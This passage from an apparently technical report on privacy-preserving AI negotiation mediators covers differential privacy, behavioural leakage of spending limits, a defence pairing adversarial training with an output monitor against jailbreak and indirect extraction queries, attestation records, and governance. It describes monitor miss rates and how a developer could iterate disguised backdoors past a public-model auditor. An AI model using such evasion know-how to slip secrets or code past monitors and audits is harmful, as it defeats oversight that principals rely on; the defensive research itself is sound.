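The remedies so far either reduce the detail in the answer or limit how often an agent can ask. Differential privacy instead adds random noise to the answer. A randomised program M satisfies it at level ε if, for any two sets of inputs x and x′ that differ only in one party's data, and for any set of possible results S,

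`Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]`

In other words, changing one party's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. At ε = 1 that factor is about 2.7, so someone who thought two values of a secret equally likely could become at most 73% sure of one of them after seeing the result. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, and the guarantee holds whatever else the recipient knows.

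A common method is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away on both sides. The amount depends on the sensitivity, Δ, which is the most that one party's data can change the exact answer:

`standard deviation of the noise = √2 × Δ / ε`

Suppose the agents of 1,000 firms each submit the price their firm pays for a component, a number between 1 and 128, and the mediator releases the average. One firm can change the average by at most 127/1,000, or 0.127. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.18, so the average is almost as useful as it would be without noise.

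With two parties, either one can change the midpoint by up to 127/2, or 63.5. The same level of privacy now requires noise with a standard deviation of about 90, though prices run only from 1 to 128. In the example, the noisy price would fall between the seller's 64 and the buyer's 96 only 22% of the time. A mediator that ignored both agents and picked a whole number from 1 to 128 at random would land in that range 26% of the time.

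Weakening the guarantee doesn't solve the problem. To reduce the standard deviation to 5 units, the principals would have to accept an ε of about 18, which lets one party's data change the probability of a result by a factor of more than 60 million. A useful price has to depend heavily on each side's limit, but differential privacy requires that it hardly depend on either. An average avoids this conflict because the recipient wants to learn about the group and doesn't need to know about any one firm.

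Trask and colleagues therefore think differential privacy is most promising for what they call aggregation flows, where somebody wants to learn a statistical fact from many people's data. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that large technology companies and the Census Bureau have used it successfully. It also warns that a vendor might promise that its software makes it impossible to identify anyone. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is meant to help organisations assess such promises. A mediator's principals should at least ask what ε is, whose data it protects, and how many results it covers.

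Privacy losses add up across results. Ten averages released at ε = 1 each have a combined ε of up to 10, and an agent could cancel out the noise by requesting the same average many times and averaging the answers. Differential privacy therefore needs a limit on runs as well.

### Noise in a series of offers

Agents that exchange offers openly, instead of each submitting one sealed number, reveal more than the final price. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (Roy and Singh, 2026) lists this as a limitation of its own system, which uses cryptography to protect the agents' data. A large first concession followed by smaller ones still reveals the reservation price. In an example from *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026), a buyer offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950 for an insurance policy, and the insurer can guess that the buyer's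 limit is about $3,000.

Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations in which limits ranged from $2,000 to $8,000, and trained three kinds of program to infer the limit from the offers. They came within 5% of the range in 82 to 83% of cases, compared with about 10% for always guessing the average. Rani then added random noise to the offers, with more in the early rounds, and the success rate fell to between 33 and 40%. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal also fell, from 97% to 90.4%, and negotiations took about 43% longer.

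Those programs had learned from offers without noise, but one that adapted to the noise did only slightly better than the same kind without adaptation (34.1%, compared with 32.5%). A more serious limitation is that the simulated observer only watched, while a real counterparty can choose its own offers to test where the buyer stops.

Rani describes the method as differentially private, but the formal guarantee is too weak to matter. Rani calculates each round's ε as the sensitivity divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The sensitivity is 1, and the standard deviation is below 0.25 in each of the first two rounds and below 0.05 in the third. The total ε therefore exceeds 4 + 4 + 20 = 28, which allows a change in the private input to make an output over a trillion times more likely. The proof also assumes that the program caps its offers at a public ceiling, but in the simulations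 it capped them at the buyer's secret limit. Rani acknowledges both problems and relies on the simulated results as practical evidence.

A mediator can avoid most of this leakage by keeping the offers inside the enclave and releasing only the outcome. This doesn't solve the harder case, where the outcome is itself free text.

### Training and monitoring a model that reads secrets

When a model answers questions about a confidential document, the principals cannot list every acceptable answer in advance. Somebody has to separate what an answer should contain from what it should omit, and Trask and colleagues point out that this can be difficult even for people. For example, it is hard to remove the personal information from a brain scan without damaging the data a cancer researcher needs.

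Duddu and He tested whether software can do this inside an enclave. Their system, the Trusted Model Environment, has two defences. The first is latent adversarial training, which makes the model less likely to repeat protected phrases. During training, an algorithm disturbs the model's internal activations, h, by a small amount, δ, chosen to make the model disclose a secret. The training then adjusts the model's parameters, θ, so that it resists even the worst disturbance of size r or less:

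`minimise over θ: E[max over |δ| ≤ r of −log(1 − P(leak; h + δ))] + β × KL`

The first term becomes large when the disturbed model is likely to leak. KL measures how far the model's behaviour has moved from the original, so the second term helps keep training from damaging the model's other abilities. The weight β sets the balance between the two terms.

In the second defence, a separate language model called the output monitor checks whether the finished answer reveals anything protected, directly or through a description. If the monitor flags the answer, a paraphraser rewrites it without the protected material. If the monitor's verdict is unreadable, the system treats the answer as a leak.

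Duddu and He ran three open models (Ministral-8B, gemma-2-9b and OLMo-2-7B) on three tasks:

- **Document questions.** One party supplies a document, and others ask questions about it. There were 250 documents with five questions each.
- **Shared categories.** Each party supplies a private set of short texts, and the model reports only which subject categories appear in every set. There were 250 texts in 14 categories.
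- **Database search.** The model answers questions from a private collection of 1,000 passages without revealing their protected details. There were 250 questions.

The study used three kinds of query. Ordinary queries ask the model to do the task. Adversarial queries come from two published methods for generating text that makes a model ignore its restrictions. Indirect queries are meant to get the model to disclose a secret in disguised form.

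The table shows the proportion of released answers that repeated a protected phrase word for word. Each cell lists the results for Ministral, gemma and OLMo, in that order.

| Task and query | Enclave alone | With training | With training and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, ordinary | 0.01, 0.02, 0.00 | 0.09, 0.05, 0.06 | 0.01, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Documents, adversarial | 1.00, 1.00, 0.57 | 0.18, 0.11, 0.16 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 |
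| Documents, indirect | 0.54, 0.22, 0.63 | 0.18, 0.33, 0.14 | 0.01, 0.05, 0.01 |
| Categories, ordinary | 0.07, 0.06, 0.21 | 0.09, 0.09, 0.11 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.04 |
| Categories, adversarial | 1.00, 0.99, 0.49 | 0.09, 0.13, 0.09 | 0.02, 0.04, 0.03 |
| Categories, indirect | 0.31, 0.15, 0.64 | 0.10, 0.14, 0.11 | 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 |
| Database, ordinary | 0.07, 0.00, 0.09 | 0.06, 0.14, 0.02 | 0.01, 0.00, 0.00 |
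| Database, adversarial | 1.00, 0.99, 0.79 | 0.11, 0.23, 0.03 | 0.01, 0.03, 0.00 |
| Database, indirect | 0.94, 0.61, 1.00 | 0.23, 0.89, 0.11 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.01 |

With the enclave alone, two of the three models revealed a protected phrase almost every time an adversary asked for one. OLMo also leaked in 21% of ordinary category queries. With both defences, all leak rates were 5% or lower, and so were the rates of indirect disclosure, such as through a paraphrase, as judged by a separate language model.

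Training alone was unreliable. It greatly reduced leakage under adversarial queries but increased all three models' leakage under ordinary queries about documents. On indirect database queries, it raised gemma's leakage from 61% to 89%. The monitor and paraphraser brought these figures back down, so a builder shouldn't use the training without them.

The defences caused little loss of accuracy on most tasks. Duddu and He scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how well it matched the correct one. On document questions, the scores fell from 0.637 to 0.624 for Ministral, from 0.813 to 0.804 for gemma, and from 0.731 to 0.714 for OLMo. Database scores fell by between 0.016 and 0.033. On shared categories, two models' scores barely changed, but gemma's fell from 0.778 to 0.638. The models lost between 0.6 and 5.3 percentage points on unrelated tests of general knowledge and common sense.

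The delays from checking and rewriting, given earlier as 8.6 and 29.4 seconds, shrink when the mediator handles several parties' answers together. In a batch of four, checking and rewriting took about 16 seconds per answer, compared with about 60 seconds for an answer on its own.

### How far to trust the leakage figures

Duddu and He marked the protected phrases in advance with a program called Presidio, which looked for names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers. If Presidio missed a secret, the training did not protect it, the monitor did not look for it, and the scoring did not count its disclosure. Duddu and He therefore describe their figures as a lower bound on the true leakage. A trade secret or a negotiating position would usually fall outside Presidio's categories, so the principals would have to mark it themselves.

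The judge of indirect leakage was also Qwen3-8B, the same model as the monitor. If Qwen3-8B fails to recognise some kind of paraphrase, the monitor will release it and the judge will not count it. On shared categories, the judge's figures matched the word-for-word figures for every model and kind of query. Perhaps the models disclosed nothing indirectly on this task, or perhaps the judge couldn't tell when they did. Human reviewers, or a judge from a different family of models, could settle this.

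When tested separately on 200 answers per model and task, the monitor caught 93 to 98% of leaks on document questions, 87 to 90% on database search, and 75 to 95% on shared categories. In the worst case it missed 13 leaks. The low overall leak figures therefore depend on both defences, because the training leaves fewer leaks for the monitor to catch.

Duddu and He also tried queries designed to get past both the monitor and the model, but these had little effect after the training. The guarantee is still empirical. It covers only the attacks they tried, on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a new attack could do better. Even a leakage rate of 1% is too high if an agent can make unlimited queries. If each answer leaked independently, the agent would have an even chance of at least one disclosure after 69 queries at that rate, or after 14 at a rate of 5%.

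Duddu and He dropped every question whose correct answer overlapped with a protected phrase, so the models never had to choose between answering correctly and keeping a secret. This is the most important limitation for a negotiation, because a mediator that sets a price must make that choice when the correct price depends on the secret.

### Secrets that nobody states

The announcement "deal at 80" contains neither 96 nor any description of it, so a monitor looking for the buyer's limit has no reason to object. A cleverer monitor might calculate the limit from the price and realise that the seller can too. But the paraphraser could not help, because "eighty" reveals as much as "80". Only changing or withholding the price would protect the limit, and the principals need to make that decision when they choose the rule.

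A conversation can also reveal a spending limit that isn't in the agent's instructions. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a buyer's agent shop for headphones using only a description of its customer. They wrote six descriptions, from a graduate student to an audiophile, and assigned each a target limit between $50 and $500 that the agent never saw. A separate model then read each conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay.

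Across 360 conversations, the estimates rose by an average of $1.00 for every extra dollar in the target. Alavi and Nozari then had a model remove occupations, possessions and other clues to the customer's identity from the transcripts, and the increase fell only to $0.93. The agent's behaviour had revealed the limit. For example, the student's agent deliberated over whether a better pair was worth an extra $40, while the audiophile's agent asked about technical specifications and did not object to a price of $399.99.

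Removing the dollar amounts instead made the estimates far too high, averaging $1,390 for the audiophile, but they still ranked the six customers correctly. A seller can use that ranking to decide whom to charge more.

These results probably overstate how well a seller could infer a real customer's limit. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, played the buyer, the seller and the judge, so the judge may have found the buyer's habits unusually easy to interpret. Alavi and Nozari also assigned the target limits themselves, to fictional people. Only 58% of the individual estimates made from full transcripts were within 25% of the target.

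A second set of conversations offers a more useful comparison for someone instructing an agent. In these, the agent was given an exact budget and told to keep it confidential, but it received no description of the customer. The estimates rose by only $0.21 for each extra dollar of budget. An agent that knows less about its principal has less to reveal, but it will also be worse at judging what the principal wants.

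A phrase-based monitor would not have prevented the leakage from the descriptions, because the conversations contained no stated limit to remove. Keeping the conversation inside the enclave hides it from the principals but not from the other agent. If the seller's agent infers from the buyer's questions that the buyer would pay about 96, it can refuse any price below 95, and the seller profits from the buyer's limit without receiving it. If the principals need only a price, the mediator should take one sealed number from each side, so that neither agent sees how the other behaves before the price is set.

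## Output verification: showing which program and model produced the result

When the mediator outputs a price of 80, neither side can check it by redoing the calculation, because each knows only its own number. A buyer who entered 96 can infer that the seller entered 64 only if the mediator applied the midpoint rule. The buyer would also see a price of 80 if the seller had entered 44 and a tampered program had added 10 to the midpoint.

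Before sending their numbers, the agents check an attestation that identifies the software the enclave loaded at launch. This attestation is not tied to any particular answer, and it may leave out a language model's weights and prompt, which many programs load after they start. After the run, the principals need evidence that the agreed program, model, prompt and inputs produced the result. They may also need to show that evidence to an auditor or a court that took no part in the session.

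Pass, Shi and Tramèr, in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, give a formal account of the basic tool for this. The processor runs a program on some inputs, then signs the program together with its output:

`output = prog(inputs)`

`σ = Sign(prog, output)`

The signature does not cover the inputs, so the program must include a hash of them in its output if anyone needs to check them later.

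### A chain of signed records

Duddu and He built the Trusted Model Environment, which signs a separate record at each stage of a computation. In the formulas below, h is a hash, and every signature also covers a fresh nonce from the verifier.

1. **The model.** The enclave hashes the model's weights, including the changes made by the training against leaks: `σ_model = Sign(h(weights))`.
2. **The inputs.** It hashes each party's private input x, which fixes the input without publishing it: `σ_in = Sign(h(x))`.
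3. **The answer.** It ties the prompt, the inputs, the model and the answer together: `σ_answer = Sign(h(prompt, σ_in, σ_model, answer))`.
4. **The monitor.** It records which monitor examined that answer and what it concluded: `σ_monitor = Sign(h(monitor, σ_answer, verdict))`.
5. **The rewriter.** If the monitor flagged the answer, the enclave records the new text: `σ_rewrite = Sign(h(rewriter, σ_answer, new text))`.

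The third record contains the first two, and the last two contain the third. If the host swaps the weights or alters an input, the hashes from that point on won't match.

A verifier traces the signatures back to Intel and NVIDIA, checks the nonce, and recomputes the hashes of whatever it can see. The buyer can recompute the hashes of its own number and the released price, but not the hash of the seller's number. Duddu and He therefore assume that the owner of a private input publishes a commitment to it, a hash that the verifier can compare with the one in the record. If the two sides later go to court, the seller can reveal its number and anyone can confirm that it is the one the mediator used.

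If a record contains a plain hash of a reservation price, the price is as easy to guess as a hidden price on a credential, although Duddu and He write that hashes of private values reveal nothing about them. Each agent should therefore add a long random number, called a salt, to its input before the enclave hashes it.

The monitor's verdict applies to the original answer, so no record certifies that the rewritten text is free of secrets. A counterparty who sees a rewriter's record also learns that the original answer contained something protected. An auditor may need the last two records, but the counterparty usually shouldn't get them.

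The model's output in these experiments is also partly random, so two runs on the same inputs can produce different answers, each with a valid chain of records. The program can remove this ambiguity by fixing the random seed in advance and including it in the third record.

The chain also stops at the edge of the enclave. If the mediator asks an outside agent to value the goods, its records show what that agent replied but not how the agent reached the figure. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of enclaves for AI agents, lists attestation across chains of agents as an open problem.

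### One signature for four parties

Requesting a signature from the hardware takes longer than hashing, so the Trusted Model Environment can cover several parties with one signature. It uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. Suppose that parties A, B, C and D each ask a question in the same batch. The enclave makes a leaf for each party from its request, its answer and a salt:

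`L_C = h(request of C, answer to C, salt of C)`

It then combines the four leaves, and the hardware signs only the root:

`root = h(h(L_A, L_B), h(L_C, L_D))`

C receives its answer and salt, D's leaf L_D, the combined hash h(L_A, L_B), and the signed root. It checks them as follows:

1. C computes its own leaf, L_C, from its request, answer and salt.
2. It hashes L_C together with L_D to get h(L_C, L_D).
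3. It hashes h(L_A, L_B) together with that result to get the root.
4. It compares this root with the signed one, and checks the signature and nonce.

If the host changed C's answer in transit, the first step gives the wrong leaf and the last comparison fails. C sees only hashes of the other parties' data. The salt matters most for D, because C receives D's leaf directly. Without the salt, if C knew D's request, it could try every likely answer until one gave L_D. The tree also scales well, since each party in a batch of 1,024 would need ten hashes from the enclave, compared with two here.

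However, C cannot tell from the tree what A received. A buyer and a seller need to know that they got the same price, so the mediator should put the price in a single leaf that both can open.

Duddu and He found that hashing the weights, which the system does once at startup, took 58 to 68 seconds. Hardware attestation then added 0.02 to 0.18% to the running time. In a faster version, the enclave creates its own signing key, the hardware attests that key once, and the enclave uses it to sign all later records. This added at most 0.014%.

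A mediator that restarts between negotiations to clear old secrets has to rehash the model's weights each time. In a session with only one question for the model, the minute spent hashing would be longer than everything else combined.

### What PAL\*M can attest about a model

The hash of a model's weights does not show how the model was trained or how well it performs. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends signed records to cover both. Its system also uses Intel's TDX and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor, and it links the inputs of an operation to its outputs. The last column of the table shows the share of total running time spent on measurements and attestation, with any dataset read from disk.

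| Operation | What the record ties together | Share of running time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing a dataset | The original data and the processed data | 38% |
| Describing a dataset | The data and the distribution of some attribute, such as word length | 43% |
| Training | The data, settings, model design and finished model | 6% |
| Fine-tuning | The original model, the new data and the adjusted model | 1–2% |
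| Quantization, which compresses a model | The original and compressed models | 5% |
| Evaluation | The model, the test questions and the score | 0.2–11% |
| One answer | The question, the model and the answer | 46–66% |
| A chat session of 50 questions | The same, plus the conversation so far | 4–11% |

Hashing the whole model increased the time to answer one question with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds. Spread over 50 questions, the same hashing added little time per question.

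The session record suits a mediator that lets agents argue their case over several messages, because an earlier message can influence a later answer. A record of only the last question would not show what else the model had read.

Large datasets required a different kind of hash. They don't fit in protected memory, so the program reads them from a disk that the host controls, often in random order, and an ordinary running hash would change with the order. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead hash each record d together with its position and multiply the results, keeping the remainder after division by a large prime number q:

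`H = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n) mod q`

The product doesn't depend on the order of multiplication, but it changes if the host replaces a record, repeats it or moves it to another position.

Verifiers can also link these records. One record could show that a model was fine-tuned on an agreed set of contracts, and the next could show that the same model produced the answer. The verifier still needs a trusted source for the hash of the genuine contracts. Chantasantitam and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches protocol designs for flaws, and confirmed that an attacker who controls the host cannot forge or replay a record. They assumed sound hardware and excluded physical attacks and side channels.

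### Four claims about a result

A valid set of records doesn't prove that the answer is right, though a principal could easily assume it does. The table shows what the enclave supports and what it doesn't.

| Claim | What supports it | Does the enclave supply this? |
|---|---|---|
| This code ran | A measurement that matches the approved program | Yes, if the hardware is sound |
| This model ran, with this prompt and these inputs | The hash of the weights and the record of the answer | Yes, on the same condition |
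| The answer is correct | For ordinary code, reading or proving the program; for a model, its accuracy on similar cases | No |
| The answer is fair | The principals' agreement to the rule, or the judgement of someone they both accept | No |

A principal who has read the midpoint-rule program can infer the third claim from the first, because the program does the same calculation every time. No one can predict a language model's answers in the same way by reading its billions of parameters.

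A correct answer can also be unfair. Suppose the mediator's rule sets the price one unit above the seller's limit. If the buyer's limit is 96 and the seller's is 64, the price is 65 and the buyer gets 31 of the 32 units of surplus. The records would still be valid. An instruction in a model's prompt to favour the buyer when in doubt could have a similar effect, and the records would show only that the model received it. Each principal therefore has to read the prompt as well as check its hash.

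The experiments by Duddu and He are more recent than the graph-colouring test and closer to mediation. On the shared-categories task, which is the closest to a mediator's work, the three models scored between 0.64 and 0.69 out of 1 with all the defences running. A model that names three categories, gets two right and misses one it should have named would score 0.67. On database questions, the models scored between 0.62 and 0.67.

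The monitor also missed some leaks and raised false alarms. For one model's answers to database questions, 9 of the monitor's 28 alarms were false. Every one of these wrong answers and verdicts could still have a flawless chain of records.

Larger models would probably do better, and the database scoring also penalises correct answers that are worded differently. But neither task involved settling a dispute, where people may not agree on the right answer. The principals should test the model they plan to use on cases like their own. An evaluation record like those PAL\*M produces could then show that the mediator is running the model they tested.

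### Matching source code to the measured program

The first two claims are useful only if the principals know what the hashes stand for. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, points out that when the software is secret, a matching measurement shows only that something with that hash is running. The buyer's principal can't tell whether the software contains a back door. Secret weights cause a related problem. Although reading weights tells people little, access to them lets the buyer run its own tests instead of relying on the supplier's.

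An enclave measures the compiled program, so publishing the source code isn't enough to show which program ran. *Dstack* (2025) lists three things a user needs: a review of the source code, evidence that the compiled program came from that code, and an attestation that the compiled program is running. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes a system that makes all three possible. Its measurements can be traced to a specific version of published code, and each layer of software measures the next as the machine starts up.

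The usual way to check the middle link is to compile the code independently and compare the hashes. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source produces exactly the same file on any machine. Many builds aren't reproducible because compilers may insert the time or a folder name, or process files in whatever order the disk lists them, and any such difference changes the measurement. Some developers also put secret material in the program, so nobody outside the project can reproduce it.

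Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 enclave applications from a public list of open-source projects and from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces. For 88 of them, the developers did not provide source code, a reference to compare it with, or either. The researchers compiled 25 of the remaining 27 but reproduced the measurements of only ten, three of them using unpublished information from the developers. Overall, they could not reproduce the measurements of 91% of the applications. Ten of the 12 developers they interviewed said they didn't prioritise or consider reproducibility.

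The sample includes any project with an update since January 2020, so the failure rate for carefully maintained products may be lower. A failed match leaves the principals relying on the developer's word, which the attestation was supposed to make unnecessary, but it doesn't mean that the program is malicious.

With an attested build, users don't each have to compile the program. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) compiles software inside an enclave that signs a record of the source version, its dependencies, the compiler and the hash of the finished program. Outsiders need to reproduce only the build system, which can then compile many programs. They still have to trust the compiler, because a malicious one could add a back door that appears nowhere in the source code.

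### A public model as auditor of private code

Suppose the seller's firm wrote the mediator and refuses to show anyone the code. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that a publicly available model could read the private code inside an enclave and check it for whatever worries the buyer. They call the result a "soft guarantee". Imamura works out how to tie such an audit to the program that is actually running:

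1. One enclave, running public software, compiles the private code. It signs a record that links the hash of the source code to the measurement of the compiled program.
2. A second enclave, also running public software, audits the same source code. It signs a record that links the hash of the source code to the verdicts. The audit can combine bug-hunting tools, mathematical proofs and a language model with a published prompt.
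3. The buyer's agent attests the running mediator. It checks that the measurement matches the first record and that both records contain the same source hash.

The buyer then knows that the mediator came from code that received these verdicts. For a closed model, there is no first step, and the second enclave runs an agreed benchmark on the weights. Imamura's prototype of the audit step checked a Python script with a standard security scanner rather than a language model.

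The guarantee depends on the audit, and a clean verdict means only that one set of tools, with one set of settings, found no problem. A developer could run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so Imamura advises the parties relying on the program to specify the audit they require. Any other software that the audited program loads when it runs needs its own attestation. Neither side should host the auditing enclaves, because a stolen attestation key would allow forged verdicts.

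The developer can still practise against a specified audit. The auditor has to be a public model, and Shumailov and colleagues warn that open models let attackers prepare deceptive inputs offline. Suppose the seller's firm writes a mediator that adds 5 to the price whenever the seller's number ends in 7. If the auditor has an independent 10% chance of missing each new disguise of this trick, then within 22 attempts the firm has a 90% chance of finding a version that passes, which it can then submit without revealing the failures.

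The principals are safer if they keep the pricing rule in open code and confine private code to a narrower task. For example, a private model could estimate the value of the goods, while an open program limits how far that estimate can move the price.

### Proving a result with an enclave that keeps no secrets

An attested enclave run can serve the same purpose as a zero-knowledge proof. *Confidential Computing Proofs*, by Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues, compares the two. The enclave is faster and works more easily with existing code, but the verifier has to trust the hardware.

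Output verification doesn't require the enclave to hide anything from its host. *Sealed-Glass Proofs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposes using "transparent" enclaves, whose contents the host can see but cannot change, to prove and sell knowledge. Pass and colleagues study transparent enclaves as a model of hardware that leaks through side channels, and show that these enclaves can still support commitments and zero-knowledge proofs.

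This works when the host already has the secret. A seller could run the enclave on its own machine, give it a supplier's invoice, and obtain a signed statement that the supplier charged at least 60. It doesn't matter if the seller watches the enclave read the invoice, because the seller already has it. The buyer receives only the statement. The hardware needs to hide only its signing key, which the seller could otherwise use to sign any statement.

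A transparent enclave, or glass box, makes a mediator's output verifiable but lets the host read the secrets both sides submit. Suppose the seller hosts the mediator in one. The seller can read the buyer's maximum of 96, enter 96 instead of its own minimum of 64, and get a price of 96. The seller then takes all 32 units of gain, even though the approved program ran correctly and every record is valid.

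The principals can limit this damage by fixing the order of the steps. The seller enters its number first. The enclave then sends the buyer's agent a signed, salted hash of that number before the buyer's agent sends the 96. The seller still learns the buyer's limit, but too late to change its own number. The price therefore stays at 80 unless the seller can abandon the session and start another.

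## Flow governance: controlling who can change, stop or repeat the flow

A seller that hosts the mediator can abandon a session it dislikes and start another, even if the approved program runs correctly and every signature is valid. Flow governance aims to prevent this. Trask and colleagues point out that a flow can satisfy the other four guarantees without settling who has the authority to modify it. Older ways of limiting that authority include escrow and safe-deposit boxes that need several keys to open.

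### Eight powers to assign

In a mediator, authority over the flow breaks down into at least eight powers, which different people can hold.

| Power | Does the enclave constrain it? | Who should hold it in the price negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Approve new code | It reveals a change, because the measurement changes, but it will run any program | Both principals together |
| Choose the model and prompt | Only if the program measures them and signs the hashes | Both principals together |
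| Hold keys | It keeps them from the host, but the program determines who else gets them | The enclave, for one session |
| Start and stop the machine | No | A host that both principals chose |
| Restore an earlier state | Not without a reliable record of which state is the latest | Nobody |
| Read logs | It hides everything except what the program writes out | Each side, for its own submissions |
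| Delete records | It can erase its own memory, but not copies elsewhere | The program, under a rule that both principals accept |
| Admit or exclude agents | It can check a list of accepted keys, but somebody else writes the list, and the host can drop any agent's messages | Each principal, for its own agent |

An enclave enforces the rules in its code, but it does not determine who writes or replaces them. If a program requires both principals' signatures before it accepts an update, the hardware stops the host from altering that requirement. It would equally protect a program that accepts updates from the buyer alone, so each principal has to read the update rule as carefully as the pricing rule.

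### Frozen code or approved updates

The simplest arrangement is to freeze the program by having both agents accept only one measurement. This stops anyone from changing the midpoint rule, but it also prevents bug fixes.

Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues argue in *Why Should I Trust Your Code?* that cloud services cannot work this way. Reviewers still find critical vulnerabilities many years after a program's release, and weekly updates are common. A service cannot hold back an urgent patch until every user has reviewed it.

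This argument applies less to a mediator with two principals, who can stop negotiating until both have approved a fix. The wait is short if the fix changes a few lines of pricing code. But the measurement usually also covers an operating system, drivers and the software that runs the model. Neither principal can review these quickly, so they will probably have to rely on other people's reviews.

A new version should take effect only between sessions. Otherwise the seller could submit its 64 to one program and receive a price from another.

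### Votes and vetoes

The principals can write the approval rule into the enclave. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (2023) describes a system in which members of a consortium vote on proposals, such as adding a measurement to the list of trusted code. A program called the constitution counts the votes, and by default a proposal needs a strict majority.

With two principals, a strict majority requires both. If they add the host as a third member to break ties, any two members can outvote the other, so the host and the buyer could approve a mediator that takes 10 off every price. The framework allows vetoes, and giving the seller one would prevent this. However, members can also vote to change the constitution, and if that takes only a majority, the host and the buyer could abolish the seller's veto and then approve the mediator. Each principal's veto should therefore also cover changes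 to the constitution.

A veto lets either principal block a repair, perhaps because the bug works in its favour. The other principal's only remedy is then to stop using the mediator.

### Who can release the keys

A mediator needs no lasting keys if it handles one negotiation and then erases the data. But a seller who wants to show an invention to several investors may store it in encrypted form between sessions. Whoever can release the decryption key then decides which programs may read the invention.

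*Towards Decentralized Trust and Governance for SSI-Compliant EUDI Wallets* (2026) proposes splitting such a key among enclaves on several machines. A registry lists the approved versions of the wallet program. Only a copy that passes attestation as an approved version can collect enough shares to rebuild the key inside its own enclave, so whoever can edit the registry still controls the key indirectly.

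Splitting a key makes it harder to steal, but also affects how often it is available. If three hosts each run 99% of the time and fail independently, a key that needs all three shares is available 97% of the time. Requiring any two shares raises that to 99.97%, but lets two hosts release the key without the third.

The seller could also keep the key. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes such a plan for the enclave service that runs Google's Gemini models. Until September 2026, the service erased all context at the end of each task. Google now plans to store context encrypted, with the keys only on users' devices, so that an enclave can decrypt it briefly when a user makes a request. The same hardware can run a service that erases context or one that keeps it, and here Google, as the operator, made the choice.

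Builders will have to do much of this work themselves, because ANSSI judges that there is not yet mature software for tying attestation to the release of secrets.

### Public logs and outside reviewers

A provider could direct one customer to a malicious version of a program and present it as a security update. The attestation and the provider's signature would both be valid. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues propose that clients accept only programs that appear in a public ledger from which nobody can remove entries, so the provider would have to publish evidence of its own attack.

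The ledger also helps against a host that runs an old, vulnerable version. The ledger can issue a dated receipt showing that no newer version has replaced the one in use. If the host must fetch a new receipt every day, an agent's information is at most a day out of date.

A ledger deters attacks but does not prevent them. Deterrence suits a company with many customers and a reputation to protect better than it suits a single sale of an invention, where the buyer would still know the invention even if an auditor identified the culprit a month later.

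The entries are more useful if somebody has reviewed the code. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) sets out three levels, each building on the one before.

| Level | Who vouches for the program | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer's own reviewers, who sign its hash and publish the statement in a log that somebody else runs | Outsiders never see the code |
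| 2 | Outside reviewers as well, who compile the program from its source and publish signed findings | Each update either waits for them or runs without their review at first |
| 3 | Anyone, because the source code is public | The developer gives up secrecy, and reviewers can still miss serious flaws |

The drawback at the second level is worst when somebody discovers a vulnerability. The developer must either release an unreviewed patch or leave the flawed version running. The framework suggests releasing the patch with a signed promise that a review will follow by a stated date. It also recommends short-lived approvals, so that a developer can withdraw a bad version by not renewing its approval.

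In an accompanying study of more than 800 non-experts, people were more comfortable sharing data at the higher levels. The study measured how much people trusted a system, not whether the system deserved that trust.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple runs its larger AI models for iPhone users on Private Cloud Compute. Before sending data, a user's device checks that the server's software appears in a public log. Until June 2026 the service ran only on Apple chips in Apple's data centres, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the service is expanding to Google Cloud, where it uses Intel's TDX and NVIDIA's graphics processors, and the protections there are ramping up gradually over a summer preview.

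Apple publishes all the binaries and keeps an append-only ledger of the Google machines in the service. For components that could leak user data, attestation relies on at least two independent vendors, so a single stolen key should not be enough to fool a device. Apple also pays outsiders to look for flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (July 2026) reported that a researcher had used Apple's public research tools to find a flaw that compromised the service's privacy guarantees, and earned a $150,000 award. Attestation alone could not have revealed the flaw, because it was in software that Apple had approved.

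Apple alone decides which software its devices trust. Its customers already rely on Apple for their phones, so this requires little additional trust. Two rival firms would have no such reason to let one company approve their mediator, particularly if that company did business with either of them. They could copy Apple's logs and research tools but should approve the mediator themselves.

### Restarts that erase a limit

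Under any of these arrangements, the host can still refuse to run the mediator, drop an agent's messages, or block an update. Before anyone has submitted a secret, this mainly causes delay, but a restart in the middle of a negotiation can do more harm.

An enclave loses its memory when it stops. A program that needs to remember something, such as how many queries an agent has made, therefore encrypts it and gives it to the host to store. The host cannot read or alter this record, but it can return an older copy. *The Forking Way* (2024) describes a program that calculates each state s from the previous state and a new input i:

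`s₁ = f(s₀, i₁)`

The host stops the enclave, restarts it from s₀ and supplies a different input:

`s₂′ = f(s₀, i₂)`

The program now has no record of i₁. If the state included a count of the runs so far, the count has also returned to its earlier value.

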